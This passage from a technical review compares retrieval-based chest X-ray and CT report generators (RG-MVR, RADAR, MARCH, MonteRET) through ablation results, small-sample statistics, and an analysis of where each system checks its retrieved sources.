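The ablations on MIMIC-CXR switch whole components on and off. In the table, "evidence" stands for steps 2 to 4, "weights" for step 5 and "diagnosis" for the two-part prediction in step 6. The last three rows show results for different training balances between learning to write and learning to diagnose.

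| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hallucination rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 0.487 | 0.490 | 0.460 | 41.5% | 8.6% |
| Evidence only | 0.473 | 0.547 | 0.477 | 46.0% | 10.8% |
| Weights only | 0.480 | 0.550 | 0.482 | 44.7% | 10.5% |
| Diagnosis only | 0.469 | 0.532 | 0.467 | 43.9% | 10.3% |
| All three, learned balance | 0.508 | 0.518 | 0.483 | 39.1% | 8.1% |
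| All three, fixed balance | 0.469 | 0.527 | 0.467 | 48.1% | 10.7% |
| All three, only the writing weight learned | 0.469 | 0.517 | 0.462 | 46.7% | 10.4% |
| All three, only the diagnosis weight learned | 0.440 | 0.489 | 0.434 | 46.8% | 10.8% |

The table can't separate the effects of the memory summary and the retrieved evidence because the two are turned on together. Each component alone finds more abnormalities but also reports more that aren't there, the same trade-off as with R2Gen's memory. The complete system reports fewer false abnormalities than the base network only when it learns both balancing weights during training.

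The "weights only" row is hard to interpret. Its F1 nearly matches the complete system's, but two of the three inputs to be weighted come from the component that is switched off. All six of its text-overlap scores are also identical to those in the "diagnosis only" row, which may be a copying error.

### What 22 outside exams can show

The developers also tested RG-MVR on 22 exams from a hospital in Dalian, China, and its F1 fell from 0.483 to 0.071. The base network scored 0.099. The only version of RG-MVR that runs without retrieval was also included in this test and scored 0.049.

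Those scores suggest an order, but very few findings lie behind them. The 22 exams have 14 labels each, or 308 in total, and the published error rates match only one set of whole numbers, in which 23 labels are positive:

| Version | Correct positive labels | False positive labels | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 4 | 49 | 19 |
| RG-MVR | 3 | 21 | 20 |
| RG-MVR without retrieval | 2 | 21 | 21 |
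| RG-MVR, given the correct diagnoses | 14 | 5 | 9 |

With retrieval switched off, the system produced one fewer correct label and the same number of false ones. That difference is too small to support a conclusion about retrieval, and the developers didn't find it significant either. The last row shows that RG-MVR does far better when it receives the diagnoses from the radiologist's report, so much of the problem lies in recognizing diseases in images from a new hospital. Its strictest RadGraph score was 0.080 with those diagnoses and 0.082 without them, so they didn't improve the details of its reports.

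Two physicians also reviewed the reports, and here the small sample can support a firmer conclusion.

| Reports with at least one | Base network | RG-MVR | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or unsupported statement | 22 | 20 | 0.500 |
| Unsupported comparison with an earlier exam | 20 | 9 | 0.001 |
| Unsupported statement about a device or procedure | 15 | 7 | 0.021 |

Each exam has a report from both systems, so the test uses only the exams on which they differ. For comparisons, the P value implies that there were 11 such exams and that RG-MVR did better on all of them. If the two systems were equally likely to do better on each exam, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001. For devices, the P value implies a split of nine exams to one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference in comparisons and a fairly unlikely one for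 the difference in devices.

A sample of 22 reports can also show that errors are common. With 20 of them faulty, the true error rate at this hospital is probably between about 72% and 97%. But the sample is too small to establish a slight improvement, or any improvement on a finding that only a few patients have.

A larger sample wouldn't settle whether the physicians' judgments were fair. The developers matched the reports to the two systems afterwards by their text, and can't confirm which files the physicians received or whether the review was blind. The physicians also didn't assess the version without retrieval, so the reduction in false comparisons could come from any of RG-MVR's components, including those that don't involve documents.

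### RADAR: retrieving only what is missing

RG-MVR always blends in retrieved reports. Hou and colleagues argue that much of what a system retrieves repeats information already in its language model. Their system, RADAR, therefore writes a draft first, and a separate classifier predicts diseases from the image and the clinical context. RADAR keeps a sentence from the draft only if it describes a positive finding that the classifier also detected.

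Next, it retrieves the two training reports whose predicted disease probabilities are closest to the patient's. From these it keeps only sentences about positive findings that are not yet confirmed. The model then writes the final report from the images, the clinical context and both sets of sentences, and lists the findings before describing them.

Suppose the draft mentions an enlarged heart and edema, while the classifier detects an enlarged heart and an effusion. RADAR keeps the draft's sentence about the heart. If a retrieved report mentions an enlarged heart, an effusion and a rib fracture, RADAR drops the enlarged heart as a repetition and keeps the other two findings. The classifier also detected the effusion, but nothing about this patient supports the fracture. The filter removes repeated and normal findings from retrieved text, leaving the model to determine which of the remaining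 sentences are true.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.402 | 0.565 | 0.343 |
| List of findings first | 0.442 | 0.624 | 0.343 |
| List and confirmed draft sentences | 0.447 | 0.626 | 0.346 |
| List and retrieved sentences | 0.456 | 0.623 | 0.344 |
| All three | 0.460 | 0.627 | 0.346 |

Most of the improvement comes from having the model list the findings before it writes, a step that supplies no outside knowledge. Some of that gain may come from additional training, which the basic model apparently didn't get. The retrieved sentences raise macro-F1 by 0.014 and leave micro-F1 almost unchanged, which is modest support for the claim that documents help with less common findings.

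Selecting the text seems to matter. When Hou and colleagues put the same retrieved findings into the basic model's prompt, without confirmed draft sentences or a list of findings, the model did about as well as one with the same amount of training and no retrieval. Adding the confirmed sentences improved the disease labels.

One of Hou and colleagues' error cases shows the limits of using the classifier as a check. RADAR reported edema in a patient whose radiologist described an enlarged heart and a faint opacity. The draft had not mentioned edema, but a retrieved report had, and they blame overreliance on outside knowledge. The classifier had also wrongly detected edema. Because its probabilities also guide the search, a patient it wrongly labels with edema will tend to get retrieved reports that mention edema, which then appear to confirm the mistake.

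### MARCH: using reports to revise a draft

RADAR uses retrieved text to write a new report, while *MARCH*, which covers chest CT, uses it to revise a draft. A network first writes the draft from the scan. Three searches, by image, text and predicted disease, each find three similar cases. GPT-4.1 then revises the draft in light of the reports from those cases, in several separate runs. GPT-4o merges the revisions and sends the result back for comment until the runs agree or a limit is reached.

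| Version | Clinical F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.219 | 0.246 |
| One reviser, one round | 0.332 | 0.250 |
| Several revisers, one round | 0.352 | 0.251 |
| Several revisers, several rounds | 0.362 | 0.255 |
| Complete system | 0.399 | 0.257 |

The first revision brings the largest gain, and the paper doesn't make clear what the complete system adds to the version listed just above it. The choice among four GPT models hardly mattered, with F1 staying between 0.391 and 0.399. No experiment had GPT-4.1 revise the draft without retrieved reports, so some of the gain could come from rewriting alone.

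The paper compares this process to a radiology department, where more senior doctors review a trainee's report. Those doctors also look at the scan, whereas MARCH's revisers, judging by the published prompts, receive only text. In one example, the draft stated that the lungs contained no nodules, but the final report mentioned a few tiny ones, which the revisers could only have taken from other patients' reports. The final report may be correct, particularly as 45% of the test scans have a nodule, but the revisers' agreement is not evidence of nodules because they never received the scan.

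In *MonteRET*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on MARCH, tested a simpler system on the same data. Switching off retrieval lowered F1 from 0.420 to 0.219 and recall from 0.406 to 0.150. This is by far the largest effect of retrieval in any of these ablations, and it again depends on a classifier. Retrieval helped most when it searched for reports with the same predicted conditions, and helped little when it searched by image similarity.

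MonteRET instructs the language model to decide whether a condition is present by a majority vote of the retrieved reports. If the search picked those reports because they contain the conditions the classifier predicted, the vote will mostly repeat those predictions. The reports may then mainly supply the wording for a diagnosis. Lin and colleagues could have tested this by giving the model the predicted conditions without the reports, as PromptMRG does for X-rays. Qi and colleagues found a similar dependence in EviAgent, where removing the classifier let early errors misdirect the later tools.

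Four radiology residents compared MonteRET's reports on 50 scans with those of a simpler version that lacked retrieval and two other components. They didn't know which system had written which report, and all four rated MonteRET's errors as less severe. Its average ratings ranged from 0.70 to 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.30 to 1.91 for the simpler version. On 82 scans from a New York hospital, the wording improved but the clinical scores barely did. Lin and colleagues suggest that the collection lacked reports from that hospital.

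### Where to check a source

These systems check their sources at different points, which affects both the errors they can catch and what a radiologist can inspect.

| System | Point of the check | What the program compares | What a person could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Before the final report | Draft findings with the classifier's; retrieved findings with the confirmed ones | The sentences it kept and dropped |
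| RG-MVR | Before and during diagnosis, inside the network | Retrieved numbers with image features | Only the predicted labels |
| MARCH | After the draft | The draft with retrieved reports | Each revision and the reasons given for it |

An early check removes sentences before the model receives them, so the model can't copy them. It is also easy to inspect, like the filters by disease label described earlier. But it keeps or drops each sentence whole, and a check based on labels misses errors about which side a finding is on or how large it is.

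A gate inside the network can reduce the influence of a doubtful report without discarding it. But as with ICGF-CXRMate's compressed patient records, nobody can see what information the program has lost.

A system that checks a report after drafting it can assess complete statements, including the side and size of a finding. MARCH doesn't fully use this advantage, because it checks the draft against reports retrieved from other patients and never checks those reports against the scan. If the draft is right and the retrieved reports are wrong for this patient, the revision can introduce an error. Comparing every changed sentence with the scan before accepting it would be safer.

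How independent the check is may matter more than when it happens. In RADAR and MonteRET, the classifier that identifies the patient's diseases also selects the documents, so a disease it misses is probably missing from the documents too. A second image network with different training data would be more likely to give a different answer when the first is wrong. Researchers could test both ideas by keeping the generator and the documents the same, moving the check to different stages, and then replacing the classifier. They would need to count the real findings that each version removes as well as the false ones.
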